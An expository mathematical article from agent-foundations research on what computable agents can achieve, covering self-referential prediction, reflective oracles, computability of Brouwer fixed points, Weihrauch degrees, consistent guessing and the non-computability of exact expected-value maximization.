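# What computable agents can and cannot keep of idealized self-referential agent designs

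## Agents that reason about themselves, and what it means to compute a real number

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that studies idealized agents mathematically. Its researchers ask what would count as good beliefs and choices for a system with no practical limit on computing time. Much of the work starts from a defect in the standard models of rational action, which place the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems, illustrates this defect with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, is smaller than that world, and is made of the same parts as the rest of it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of a learning agent, resembles Alexei. It weighs every computable environment but is not itself computable,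 so none of those environments contains it.

An agent in Emmy's position must form beliefs about things that depend on those beliefs, such as its own next action and the actions of other agents trying to predict it. An accurate forecast may become false once somebody acts on it, so the agent needs beliefs that remain true after it acts on them. Several designs use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent set of such beliefs exists, but the theorem does not show whether a program could find it.

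### Predicting a program that does the opposite

Suppose a program P takes the source code of any other program, always halts, and returns 0 or 1 as its forecast of that program's output. Let D be a program that runs P on D's own source code and outputs the opposite of the forecast. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own source code like this. If P forecasts 1, D outputs 0, and if P forecasts 0, D outputs 1, so P is wrong about D. This diagonalization argument holds regardless of how P works or how long it takes. P can avoid the error only by never returning a forecast for D. That happens, for instance, if P forecasts by simulation, because P runs D, which runs P again, and neither finishes.

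Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate the same difficulty with a game. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If the first plays heads and the second foresees it, the second plays tails. But if the first foresees that, it plays tails too, contradicting the assumption that it plays heads. The other cases fail in the same way. A halting oracle (a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program halts) does not help, because the players may then use the oracle too, and it works only for programs without access to it.

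The usual solution is to forecast a probability. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability p that a program will output 1, and let f(p) be the actual probability of that output after the program responds to the announcement. The forecast is correct when p is a fixed point of f, meaning f(p) = p. For a mildly contrary program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, the correct forecast is p = 1/2.

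Fallenstein and colleagues consider a harder case, the contrarian machine M. It asks an oracle whether M's probability of outputting 1 is above or below 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer, so M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below; at exactly 1/2 it may answer at random. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

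- If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, again a contradiction.
- The only remaining value is 1 − q = 1/2, so q = 1/2 as well. The oracle tosses a fair coin, M inverts the result, and both conditions hold.

The freedom to randomize at equality is essential here. Suppose instead that a program receives the number p itself and outputs 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its response f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2, and f(1/2) = 0, so no p satisfies f(p) = p. Replacing a yes-or-no forecast with a probability therefore does not guarantee a solution when the response can jump.

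### Two fixed-point theorems

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem rules out this failure for responses without jumps. It applies to sets in finite-dimensional space that are non-empty, closed (they include their boundary), bounded, and convex (they contain the line segment between any two of their points). Every continuous function f from such a set to itself has a point x with f(x) = x. For the interval [0,1], this can be seen from the graph of f, which runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge without a break. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, since f(0) ≥ 0, and ends on or below it, since f(1) ≤ 1, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where f(x) = x. When several programs react to forecasts about one another, the forecasts form a point in a cube [0,1]^k, with one coordinate for each probability, and the theorem applies to this cube too.

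Kakutani's theorem extends this to maps that assign to each point x a set φ(x) of permitted responses rather than a single value. Such sets arise in game theory, where a player who is indifferent between two actions may take either or randomize. Each φ(x) must be non-empty and convex, and the graph must be closed, meaning that a limit of permitted pairs (point, response) is also a permitted pair. Under these conditions, some x belongs to its own set φ(x). In one dimension, the jump in the last example's response can be filled in with a vertical segment, so that every response between 0 and 1 is permitted at p = 1/2. The graph then crosses the diagonal at 1/2. If only 0 and 1 were permitted there, the set would not be convex and the graph would still miss the diagonal. The contrarian machine's oracle fills in the jump this way when it randomizes.

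Neither theorem gives a general method for finding the point. Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, notes the irony that Brouwer, a strong proponent of constructive mathematics, is best known for a theorem with no constructive proof. In two or more dimensions, some computable functions have no computable fixed point. Making such statements precise requires a definition of computing with real numbers, which generally have infinitely many digits.

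### Names, computable reals and computable functions

A name of a real number x is a sequence of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … where each qₙ is within 2^−n of x. Every real number has many names. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* gives two for 1/3; one begins 0, 1/4, 2/8, 5/16, 10/32, and the other begins 1/2, 2/4, 3/8, 6/16, 11/32. A real number is computable if some program produces one of its names.

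Alan Turing's 1936 paper represented real numbers by binary digits, but his 1937 correction used overlapping intervals instead. Avigad and Brattka (2012) explain why in *Computability and analysis*. Suppose a procedure for approximating a number begins with 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. The first binary digit depends on whether the number lies above or below 1/2, and later approximations may fall on either side, so the digit can't be determined yet. A number has a computable binary expansion exactly when it has a computable name (a sequence of approximations with known error bounds), but no program can convert every name into digits.

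Familiar constants such as π and e are computable, as are all real algebraic numbers. But there are only countably many programs, so all but countably many real numbers are not computable. Braverman and Cook (2008), in *Computing over the Reals*, construct a specific non-computable number from a numbered list of all Diophantine equations (polynomial equations with integer coefficients and whole-number unknowns). It is the sum of 4^−n over every n for which the nth equation has a solution. A program that could approximate this sum to any desired accuracy could find its base-4 digits, which are all 0 or 1, and so decide which equations have solutions, which no program can do.

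A function f is a computable real function if one program turns every name of x into a name of f(x). The program may read any finite number of entries of the input name before it produces each entry of the output. Braverman and Cook show how this works for the exponential function on [−1, 1]. To compute e^x within 2^−n (for n at least 4), the program reads an approximation of x within 2^−(n+4) and adds up the first n + 1 terms of the Taylor series, keeping rounding errors small. A more accurate output requires a more accurate input, and the program can compute in advance how accurate the input must be.

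Émile Borel observed in 1912, before anyone had a formal definition of an algorithm, that a computable function must be continuous. Platzer and Qian (2025), in *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions*, derive this from the fact that a program reads only finitely many entries of a name before it produces an output. Fix x and an accuracy 2^−n, and choose a name of x that is more accurate than required, with each qᵢ within 2^−(i+1) of x. Run the program on this name until it outputs a rational r within 2^−n of f(x). By then it has read no entry beyond some q_k. Now take any y within 2^−(k+1) of x. For every i up to k, the distance from qᵢ to y is at most 2^−(i+1) + 2^−(k+1), which is at most 2^−i, so q₀, …, q_k also begin a name of y. Given that name, the program reads the same entries and outputs the same r, so r is also within 2^−n of f(y). Hence f(x) and f(y) differ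 by at most 2·2^−n for every such y. Since n was arbitrary, f is continuous at x.

No program can therefore decide, from a name of x, whether x is greater than 0. The function that equals 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise jumps at 0, and a computable function cannot jump. A program that reads the entries 0, 0, 0, … must answer after finitely many of them, when x may still be 0 or a very small positive number. *Computability Models* (2022) lists the tests for equality, "less than" and "greater than" as non-computable for this reason. If x is positive, a program can eventually confirm it by finding an entry qₙ that exceeds 2^−n, but if x = 0, no finite number of entries is enough to prove that x is not positive.

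An agent with the source code of a program for x, which is what the players in Matching Pennies have, can do no better than an agent with only approximations to x. Given any program T, let x equal 2^−t if T halts after exactly t steps and 0 if T never halts. This x is computable, because we can approximate it within 2^−n by running T for n steps and returning 2^−t if T has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The source code for x is easy to write from that of T, so a program that could decide from such source code whether x is greater than 0 could also decide whether T halts. Avigad and Brattka report a more general theorem, due to Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield and independently to Ceĭtin, that a function on the computable reals is continuous there if a program computes it by turning source code for the input into source code for the output.

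A question that allows some tolerance is easier to answer. For any rational ε > 0, a program can correctly report either that x > 0 or that x < ε, because a close enough approximation always rules out either x ≤ 0 or x ≥ ε. When x is between 0 and ε, both reports are true, and which one the program gives may depend on the name of x it received. So the program solves a problem with more than one acceptable answer, but it does not compute a function of x.

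If a program's probability of outputting 1 is a computable real function of the forecast p, it is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some forecast is self-consistent. We infer this from Brouwer's theorem and the theorem that computable real functions are continuous. The response that jumped at 1/2 and had no fixed point was not computable from names of p. However, an agent needs exact comparison to pick the better of two actions whose values are real numbers.

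### Degrees of non-computability

Objects that no program computes may still be approximated in weaker senses. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) distinguish the levels of approximation that matter for agents. A number, such as e, is computable in the sense above if a program can approximate it to any accuracy specified in advance. Wyeth and colleagues call a function with this property estimable because they find "computable" ambiguous.

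A number is lower semicomputable if some program lists an increasing sequence of rationals that converges to it, without necessarily bounding the remaining error. The standard example is due to Ernst Specker, who in 1949 proved a claim that Turing had made without proof. Number all programs from 1 upwards and let s be the sum of 2^−i over every i whose program halts. Running all the programs in parallel, and adding 2^−i when program i halts, gives an increasing sequence that converges to s. But s is not computable, because a computable error bound would solve the halting problem. Once the sum is known to be within less than 2^−i of s, program i will never halt if it hasn't already, since halting would add 2^−i and push the sum above s.

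A number is limit-computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to it. The guesses may rise and fall, and there may be no way to compute how many are needed for a given accuracy. The number 1 − s is limit-computable, because subtracting each guess for s from 1 gives guesses that converge to 1 − s. But it is not lower semicomputable. If it were, s would have computable approximations from above as well as from below, and the gap between them would be a computable error bound, which s cannot have.

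Each level includes the one before it. A program that approximates a number with a known error can subtract the error from each approximation and keep the largest result so far, which gives an increasing sequence. The same definitions apply to functions, with one program that takes the argument as an extra input. Some problems cannot be solved at any of the three levels. Brattka cites a 2008 result of Le Roux and Ziegler that a computable sequence in [0,1] may have no limit-computable cluster point.

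### One program for all cases, or one for each

A problem is uniformly computable if a single program solves every instance. It is computable case by case if every computable instance has some computable solution, possibly found by a different program each time. The second property can hold for trivial reasons. For any particular x, the question of whether x is greater than 0 has a computable answer, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, but the difficulty is in knowing which one.

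The intermediate value theorem separates the two notions in a less trivial way. The theorem is that a continuous function h on [0,1] with h(0) < 0 < h(1) has a zero. If h is computable, then it has a computable zero. Brattka recounts that Turing observed this for a special case and Specker for the general one. If h is zero at some rational number, that number is a computable zero. Otherwise, one can compute a zero by repeatedly halving the interval, because h is never 0 at a midpoint and its sign there can be found in finite time. The proof doesn't provide a way to tell which of the two cases holds.

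No single program finds a zero for every such h. Let h rise from −1 at 0 to a small value ε at 1/3, stay at ε until 2/3, and then rise to 1. If ε is positive, the only zero is to the left of 1/3; if ε is negative, it is to the right of 2/3. Given the name 0, 0, 0, … for ε, a supposed zero-finding program must eventually output an approximation r within 1/12 of a zero. By then it has read only finitely many entries, which are also compatible with some small positive and small negative values of ε, so it could output the same r for those values. If r is at least 1/2, it is wrong for the positive values, and if r is below 1/2, it is wrong for the negative ones.

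The same holds for fixed points on the interval, since f(p) = p − h(p)/3 maps [0,1] to itself and its fixed points are the zeros of h. An agent that must handle any situation it meets needs uniform computability, though case-by-case computability may be enough for a single agent with a fixed set of beliefs.

### Two questions for every design

The levels above measure how non-computable the exact object from the existence proof is when that object is a single number or function. A different measure applies to the task of finding a solution. *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (Brattka, Gherardi and Pauly, 2017) treats a theorem of the form "for every x there is a y" as the problem of producing y from x, and compares such problems by whether a solution to one can be computably turned into a solution to the other.

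A computable approximation can lose a lot, as the function f just described shows. Set ε = 0.003 and let f(p) be the probability that a program outputs 1 after receiving the forecast p. A forecast of 2/3 is off by only about 0.001, because f(2/3) is about 0.6657, but the only forecast for which f(p) = p exactly is about 0.332.

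## How hard it is to find a Brouwer fixed point

A program can find a nearly correct forecast, such as the forecast of 2/3 in the last example, by searching. Let f be a continuous map from the cube [0,1]^k to itself, let ε be a positive rational number, and let |x − y| be the largest difference between x and y in any coordinate. The program receives a name of f, meaning approximations that determine f on the whole cube to any accuracy. It goes through the points with rational coordinates, computes f at each with increasing accuracy, and stops when it confirms that |f(r) − r| < ε for some point r.

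This search always ends. By Brouwer's theorem, f has a true fixed point x*, and because f is continuous, every rational point close enough to x* satisfies the inequality. A program can confirm a strict inequality in finite time, so approximate fixed points are uniformly computable. Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, note that Brouwer already saw that the theorem has an approximate version with a constructive proof.

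The search can still take a very long time. Suppose f never increases the distance between two points, and ε is slightly above 0.01. On a grid with spacing 0.01, the grid point nearest to x* is at most 0.005 away from it, so f moves that grid point by at most 0.01. The grid has 101 points for a single forecast, but about 10^20 for ten forecasts about ten interacting programs.

### A near miss can be far from every fixed point

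Consider the map f(x) = x + a + max(0, 1/3 − x) − max(0, x − 2/3) on [0,1], where a is between −1/3 and 1/3. If x lies outside the middle third of the interval, f first moves it to the nearer end of the middle third. Then f adds a.

With a = 0.01, the only fixed point is 2/3 + 0.01, or about 0.677. With a = −0.01, it is 1/3 − 0.01, or about 0.323. With a = 0, every point of the middle third is fixed. In the first two cases, f moves the point x = 1/2 by only 0.01, but the fixed point is about 0.18 away. A stricter tolerance does not help, because for any nonzero a, however small, f moves 1/2 by only |a| and the fixed point is still more than 1/6 away.

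A useful error bound exists when f is a contraction, meaning |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for some L below 1. If x* is the fixed point and f moves x by at most ε, then |x − x*| ≤ |x − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ ε + L|x − x*|, so x is within ε/(1 − L) of x*. With L = 0.9, the error is at most 10ε. The plateau map preserves distances within the middle third, so it has no such bound.

The plateau map also shows why no program finds fixed points uniformly, even in one dimension. Its fixed point jumps from below 1/3 to above 2/3 as a changes from negative to positive, but a program that has read only finitely many entries of the name 0, 0, 0, … cannot rule out either sign of a.

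Each map in this family still has a computable fixed point if a is computable, namely 1/2 when a = 0, and otherwise 1/3 + a or 2/3 + a. Every computable map of the interval has one too, by the halving argument for zeros. The only difficulty in one dimension is selecting the right program.

### The consistent guessing problem

In two dimensions, there may be no right program to select. The reason involves the program D, which does the opposite of what a forecaster predicts. The consistent guessing problem requires assigning 0 or 1 to every program, matching the output of each program that halts with 0 or 1. A program that never halts can be assigned either value.

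No program P solves this problem, because D would then halt and P's guess about D would be wrong.

The possible guesses form a tree. If we number the programs 1, 2, 3, …, a string b₁b₂…bₙ of zeros and ones belongs to the tree when no program i up to n halts within n steps with an output that contradicts bᵢ. A program can check this for any string. The tree is infinite, because for every n we can write down the outputs that have appeared within n steps and fill the other places with zeros. An infinite path through the tree is a consistent guess about all programs, so the tree has no computable infinite path.

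Weak König's lemma (WKL) is the theorem that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. WKL also stands for the problem of finding such a path from a description of the tree. Stephen Kleene gave the first example of a computable infinite binary tree with no computable infinite path. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) shows how to turn such a tree into a map of the square.

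### A computable map with no computable fixed point

Moving every point halfway towards a non-computable point c trivially avoids computable fixed points, but this map is not computable either. In 1963 Orevkov constructed a map that a program can compute at every computable point of the square and that moves every such point. Orevkov's map has no continuous extension to the whole square, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply to it. In 1985 Baigger modified the construction to obtain a computable map of the whole square with no computable fixed point.

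Potgieter describes the construction in stages.

1. Read each string as the first binary digits of a number in [0,1]. A string outside the tree then excludes an interval of numbers. With some care at the endpoints, this gives a computable list of intervals J₁, J₂, … that overlap only at their ends. They cover every computable number, because a computable sequence of digits must leave the tree at some point. They miss the numbers whose digits follow an infinite path. Let A be the set of missed numbers.
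2. Let Cₙ be the union of the rectangles Jₖ × Jₗ with k and l up to n. These regions grow, and every point with two computable coordinates eventually lies inside one of them.
3. Let vₙ be the point where the diagonal of the square first leaves Cₙ, so that both of its coordinates are the same number. As n grows, this number rises towards the smallest member of A, which is lower semicomputable but not computable.
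4. At stage n, move the points well inside Cₙ and leave the points outside it where they are. Near the boundary of Cₙ, move points by a small amount towards vₙ. When the next rectangles arrive, keep the earlier movement deep inside Cₙ, and near the old boundary gradually turn the direction of movement from vₙ to vₙ₊₁.

If the changes at each stage stay below a bound that shrinks at a known rate, the maps converge to a computable map f. Every computable point ends up deep inside some Cₙ, so f moves it. The fixed points of f are the points outside all the regions. Each has at least one coordinate that belongs to A and is therefore not computable. At a coarse scale, f resembles a map that pulls every point towards one non-computable point on the diagonal.

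The construction needs two dimensions because its last step rotates an arrow from one direction to another without shrinking it to zero. On a line, a movement to the right can only become a movement to the left by passing through zero, and a point with zero movement is a fixed point.

Let f(p, q) = (f₁(p, q), f₂(p, q)) be Baigger's map, and let p and q be forecasts of the probabilities that two programs output 1. The programs can be ordinary probabilistic programs that read names of p and q and toss coins, so that the first outputs 1 with probability f₁(p, q) and the second with probability f₂(p, q). Both forecasts are correct only if (p, q) is a fixed point of f, so we infer from Baigger's theorem that no program can produce names of two correct forecasts.

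### Isolated fixed points are computable

Potgieter observes that Baigger's map has no isolated fixed point, meaning one with no other fixed point nearby. Its fixed points fill horizontal and vertical lines across the square. Every computable map without computable fixed points also lacks isolated fixed points, because an isolated fixed point of a computable map is always computable.

To prove this, let x* be an isolated fixed point of f, and choose a closed box B with rational corners that contains x* and no other fixed point. The following program finds x* to within 2^−k.

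- Divide B into finitely many closed boxes with sides no longer than 2^−(k+1).
- For each small box, compute better and better lower bounds for the smallest value of |f(x) − x| on the box. This is possible because a program can compute how close two points must be for their values under f to be close, so finitely many sample points are enough for each bound.
- Discard a box when its lower bound becomes positive.
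- Stop when all remaining boxes fit into a cube with side 2^−k, and output a rational point of that cube.

If a small box doesn't contain x*, the smallest value of |f(x) − x| on it is positive, so the program eventually discards it. The boxes that contain x* lie within 2^−(k+1) of it in every coordinate, so together they fit in a cube with side 2^−k. The program therefore stops. It never discards a box that contains x*, so its output is within 2^−k of x*.

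The program contains the corners of B, so it differs from one isolated fixed point to another. If f has exactly one fixed point, B can be the whole cube, and a single program works for all such maps. In a related result, *Brouwer's fixed point theorem with sequentially at most one fixed point* (2011) proves constructively that an exact fixed point exists if any two sequences of better and better approximate fixed points approach each other. For the plateau map, the program above succeeds for every a other than 0. It takes longer as a approaches 0, and at a = 0 it never stops.

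A non-empty closed set with no isolated points is uncountable. We combine this with the argument above to derive that a computable map with no computable fixed point has uncountably many fixed points. So a computable map with finitely or countably many fixed points has at least one that is computable.

### Comparing problems by reduction

Baigger's map shows that some instances have no computable solution. To measure how hard it is to find a solution in general, we need a way to compare problems, and Klaus Weihrauch introduced one in the late 1980s. Problem A is Weihrauch reducible to problem B if there are two programs that together turn solutions to B into solutions to A. The first turns every instance of A into an instance of B. The second takes the original instance of A and a solution to the instance of B, and produces a solution to the instance of A. It must work for every solution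 to the instance of B, because a solver may return any of them.

In their survey, Brattka and colleagues equivalently describe A as reducible to B if a machine can solve A by consulting a solver for B exactly once. Two problems have the same Weihrauch degree if each reduces to the other.

The plateau map gives a small example. Let A be LLPO, the problem of picking, from two real numbers u and v in [0,1], one that is at least as large as the other. Let B be the problem of finding a fixed point of a continuous map of the interval. The first program computes a = (u − v)/3 and produces a name of the plateau map for this a. The second program reads a name of a fixed point x and outputs u if it first confirms that x > 1/3, or v if it first confirms that x < 2/3. If both inequalities hold, then u = v and either output is correct. So comparing two numbers reduces to finding a fixed point. The reverse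 reduction fails because one comparison is not enough to find a fixed point to arbitrary accuracy.

According to *Weihrauch Complexity* (Brattka, Marcone and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, one practical reason to determine a problem's degree is that it helps to show whether weaker or approximate versions of the problem are solvable.

### Choosing a point from outside information

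A program can confirm that a point is not fixed, but generally not that it is. So the only information it gets about the set of fixed points is a growing list of boxes that contain none. Closed choice is the problem of finding a point in a non-empty closed set from such a list. Brattka, de Brecht and Pauly (2010), in *Closed Choice and a Uniform Low Basis Theorem*, describe it as finding a solution from information about what is not a solution.

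Closed choice on a cube reduces to WKL. Repeatedly halving the cube produces boxes, each labeled by a string of zeros and ones. A string stays in the tree until the list of excluded boxes covers its box. An infinite path gives a nested sequence of boxes that shrinks to a point of the closed set. Any solver for WKL can therefore find Brouwer fixed points in every dimension.

Sets of fixed points, however, are not arbitrary closed sets. Connected choice is closed choice with a guarantee that the set is connected, or in one piece. In the paper on connected choice, Brattka and colleagues prove that finding a fixed point has the same Weihrauch degree as connected choice in the same dimension.

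The step from a map to a connected set uses a topological index and builds on work by Joseph Miller. The index is a whole number that a program can compute from the behaviour of f on the boundary of a region, provided that no fixed point lies on the boundary. If the index is not zero, the region contains a fixed point. The index of the whole cube is not zero, and the indices of separate regions add up. So whenever the excluded boxes split the rest of the cube into separate pieces, at least one piece has a non-zero index, and the program continues with that piece. The nested pieces shrink to a connected set of fixed points. In one dimension, the program follows an interval where f(x) − x has opposite signs at the two ends.

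A program can turn a connected set A into a map whose fixed points are exactly the points of A. It computes a shrinking sequence of connected regions around A, chooses a point in each, and links successive points by paths that stay inside the regions. It then builds a map that moves every point outside A a small distance, in directions that follow these paths inwards.

In dimension one, a connected closed set is an interval [l, r]. The list of excluded boxes approximates l from below and r from above, and the task is to name a number between l and r.

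From dimension two upwards, connected choice has the same degree as WKL. The proof for dimension three turns an arbitrary closed set A in [0,1] into a connected set in the cube, made of three parts:

- on the bottom face, all points (x, y, 0) with x in A;
- on the top face, all points (x, y, 1) with y in A;
- between them, all points (x, y, z) with both x and y in A.

The vertical segments join every line on the bottom to every line on the top, so the set is connected. Given a point (x, y, z) in the set, a program can confirm either z < 2/3 or z > 1/3. If z < 2/3, then x belongs to A, and if z > 1/3, then y does. Connected choice in three dimensions therefore solves closed choice for arbitrary subsets of the interval, which is as hard as WKL.

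The square is harder. The fixed points in Baigger's construction form a grid of lines, and each point (x, y) on the grid has at least one coordinate in A. So no fixed point is computable, but we cannot tell which coordinate is in A. This ambiguity matters because, as Brattka and colleagues show, a device that supplies two candidates for closed choice on the interval, at least one of them correct, cannot even be used to compare two real numbers. They prove the equivalence with WKL in dimension two by a different and longer construction.

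Limiting how fast f can change does not help much. Suppose |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. For L below 1, f has a single fixed point and a program can find it. For any L above 1, the problem is as hard as for continuous maps in general. Part of the reason is that we can replace f(x) with x + c(f(x) − x) for a small positive c. The new map has the same fixed points, and its L can be as close to 1 as we like. For L = 1, Eike Neumann showed that the problem is equivalent to closed choice for convex sets. The problem gets strictly harder with each added dimension but is always easier than WKL.

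### What the degree of WKL implies

A program with a halting oracle can solve every computable instance of WKL. At each node, it checks whether the left subtree is finite, and goes right if it is and left otherwise. But the problem requires less power than this. By the low basis theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, every computable infinite binary tree has a low path. A path is low if a halting oracle can determine which programs halt when given access to the path.

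The proof handles these programs one at a time. For each program, it forms a smaller tree from the strings in the current tree that do not make the program halt within n steps, where n is the string's length. If the smaller tree is infinite, the proof keeps only that tree, and the program never halts on any remaining path. If it is finite, the proof keeps the current tree, and the program halts on every remaining path. A halting oracle can determine which case holds, because a tree is finite exactly when a search finds a length that none of its strings reach. Some path lies in every tree the proof keeps, and the oracle can work out which programs halt when they consult that path. Brattka and colleagues prove a uniform version, in which a single procedure works for all trees.

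Every computable map of the cube therefore has a low fixed point, and every low point is limit-computable. A low path through the guessing tree also shows that consistent guessing is easier than the halting problem. If the path could be used to solve the halting problem, an ordinary halting oracle could not solve the halting problem for programs that consult the path, so the path would not be low. A consistent guesser is correct about every program that halts with output 0 or 1, but it doesn't reveal which programs halt.

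A solver also needs a minimum level of power. A consistent guesser can find a path through any computable infinite tree. For each node, there is a program that follows both branches until one dies out while the other continues, then outputs the surviving side. If we always follow the guess about this program's output, we never move from a node with an infinite branch above it into a finite branch.

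The same device can extend Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, to a consistent theory that settles every sentence of arithmetic. The construction goes through the sentences in order. For each sentence S, there is a program that searches for a proof of S or of its negation from the axioms and the sentences accepted so far. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof of S first, and 0 if it finds a proof of the negation first. We accept S if the guess for this program's output is 1, and the negation of S if the guess is 0. If the earlier sentences refute S, the program outputs 0, so the guess must be 0 and no contradiction arises. An object has PA degree if such a theory can be computed from it. Every solver for WKL has PA degree, because it can find a path through the guessing tree.

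This gives a stronger result for Brouwer's theorem than Baigger's. The reduction from WKL to fixed points turns the guessing tree into a computable map of the square, and every fixed point of this map into a consistent guess about all programs. Each fixed point has PA degree by itself. We infer this by applying the theorem of Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues to the guessing tree.

### Coin flips

Randomness does not help with this map. Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl (2013) show in *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* that no program using fair coin flips can solve every instance of WKL with positive probability. They rely on an earlier result of Jockusch and Soare. For consistent guessing, a version of the argument about D gives a direct proof.

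Suppose a program with coin flips produces a consistent guesser with positive probability. By Lebesgue's density theorem, some finite sequence of initial flips raises its chance of success above 3/4. With these flips fixed, let D be a program that simulates the guesser on D's own source code for all possible later flips, waits until one answer has a probability above 1/4, and outputs the opposite. D must halt, because the guesser answers with a probability above 3/4, so at least one of the two answers has a probability above 3/8. The guesser is then wrong about D with a probability above 1/4, which contradicts its chance of success being above 3/4. The probability of producing a consistent guesser is therefore zero, and so is the probability of finding a fixed point of the map built from the guessing tree.

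In one dimension, coin flips help, but only in a weak sense. Brattka and colleagues study how to find a zero of a continuous function on [0,1] that changes sign, which is equivalent to finding a fixed point on the interval. They first consider Las Vegas algorithms, which must succeed with positive probability on every instance and, when the coin flips are unsuccessful, must detect this in finite time and stop.

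No Las Vegas algorithm finds zeros. The proof uses an interval that is specified, as in connected choice, only by gradually ruling out the points outside it. For each successful sequence of coin flips, the machine must commit to an approximation with an error below 1/3 after reading a finite part of the input. The interval can then still shrink to its left third or its right third, and no sequence of flips can lead to a correct answer for both. We can therefore choose a third for which at most about half of the successful sequences remain successful. Sequences that the machine has already rejected stay rejected, so repeating this step shrinks the interval to a single point and the probability of success to zero. A Las Vegas algorithm does exist for finding Nash equilibria of two-player games.

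Brattka and colleagues describe a randomized method that finds zeros with positive probability but cannot always detect failure. It first tosses a coin to guess whether the set of zeros contains an interval. If the guess is yes, it outputs a random point of [0,1] and stops if the function turns out not to be zero there. If the guess is no, it looks for a zero by repeatedly subdividing [0,1], searching at each step for points where the function is not zero.

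On the plateau map, with zeros of f(x) − x as the target, this method succeeds with probability at least 1/2 for every nonzero a. For a = 0, the coin flip gives the correct guess with probability 1/2 and the random point falls in the middle third with probability 1/3, so the success rate is 1/6. If the guess is wrong in this case, the method searches the middle third forever for a point that f moves, without ever detecting that none exists.

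## Choosing the action with the highest expected value

After an agent finds its forecasts, it has to use them to choose an action. In the standard idealized design, it calculates the expected value of each action (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and takes one with the highest. Mathematicians call this step the argmax. No program can do it exactly for all real values, although it looks much easier than finding a fixed point.

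Suppose action A is worth u and action B is worth v. Naming an action at least as good as the other is exactly LLPO, the comparison problem that reduced to finding a fixed point of the plateau map. LLPO stands for "lesser limited principle of omniscience", a name from constructive mathematics. Brattka and colleagues define it for infinite sequences of zeros and ones with at most one 1. A solver must correctly report either that every even position holds 0 or that every odd position does.

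The two versions are equivalent. To compare u and v, a program writes zeros until its approximations show which number is larger, then writes a 1 in an even place if it is u and in an odd place if it is v. If the solver reports that the odd places hold only zeros, then u is at least as large as v, and if it reports that the even places do, then v is at least as large as u. Conversely, let u be the sum of 2^−n over the even places n that hold a 1, and v the same sum over the odd places. At most one of them is positive, so if u is at least as large as v, then v = 0 and the odd places hold only zeros.

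### Values that agree as far as anyone has computed

Suppose a program has computed the expected values of two actions to within 10^−30 and obtained 1/2 for each. Either action may still be slightly better, or the values may be equal, in which case no further computation will reveal a difference.

A program that reads the name 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, … for the expected value of each of two actions must choose one after reading finitely many entries. Those entries are also consistent with the rejected action being slightly better, and in that case the program would make the same choice and be wrong.

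Having the source code of the two values does not help either. For any program C that chooses between actions A and B, we can write programs for their values, u and v, that run C on their own source code and output 1/2 until C chooses. If C chooses A after t steps, v rises to 1/2 + 2^−t, and if C chooses B, u does instead. So C either chooses the worse action or never chooses.

For a single pair of values, one of the programs "choose A" and "choose B" is correct. But a policy specifies an action for every history the agent may encounter, and there may be no program that makes infinitely many choices correctly. Suppose an environment shows the agent a random number i, the agent chooses A or B, and the environment then runs program i. If the program halts with output 1, the agent receives a reward at that moment if it chose A; if the program halts with output 0, the agent receives the reward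 if it chose B. The reward shrinks by a fixed factor with each step of delay, so running program i for long enough gives the value of either action to any desired accuracy.

An optimal policy must choose A whenever program i outputs 1 and B whenever it outputs 0, so it solves the consistent guessing problem. We conclude that a computable environment may have no computable optimal policy. Brattka and colleagues show more generally that solving infinitely many instances of LLPO at once has the same Weihrauch degree as WKL.

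These results assume that the agent has only approximations of the expected values. *Foundational Analysis Of The Solvability Complexity Index* (2026) notes that finding the sign of a real number is trivial in a model of computation where exact comparison with 0 is a single step. An agent can also compare expected values exactly if all its probabilities and payoffs are fractions. But it can generally only approximate values that depend on infinitely many future rewards or on how likely a program is to output 1.

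### A small tolerance makes the choice computable

A program can find an action whose value is within ε of the best by computing each action's value to within ε/2 and taking the action with the highest approximation. The approximations are fractions, so the program can compare them exactly. If action A's approximation is at least as large as action B's, then A's value is at least B's value minus ε. This works for any finite number of actions.

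The losses add up over a series of choices. Suppose each reward counts γ times as much as one received a step earlier, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every action is within δ of the best one available, the agent loses at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0001 per step leads to a total loss of at most 0.01.

The choice may now depend on how the agent approximated the values. Suppose A is worth 0.700, B is worth 0.701, and ε is 0.01. One agent computes 0.703 for A and 0.699 for B, and chooses A. Another computes 0.698 for A and 0.703 for B, and chooses B. Both agents' estimates are within the allowed error of 0.005, and both choices are acceptable.

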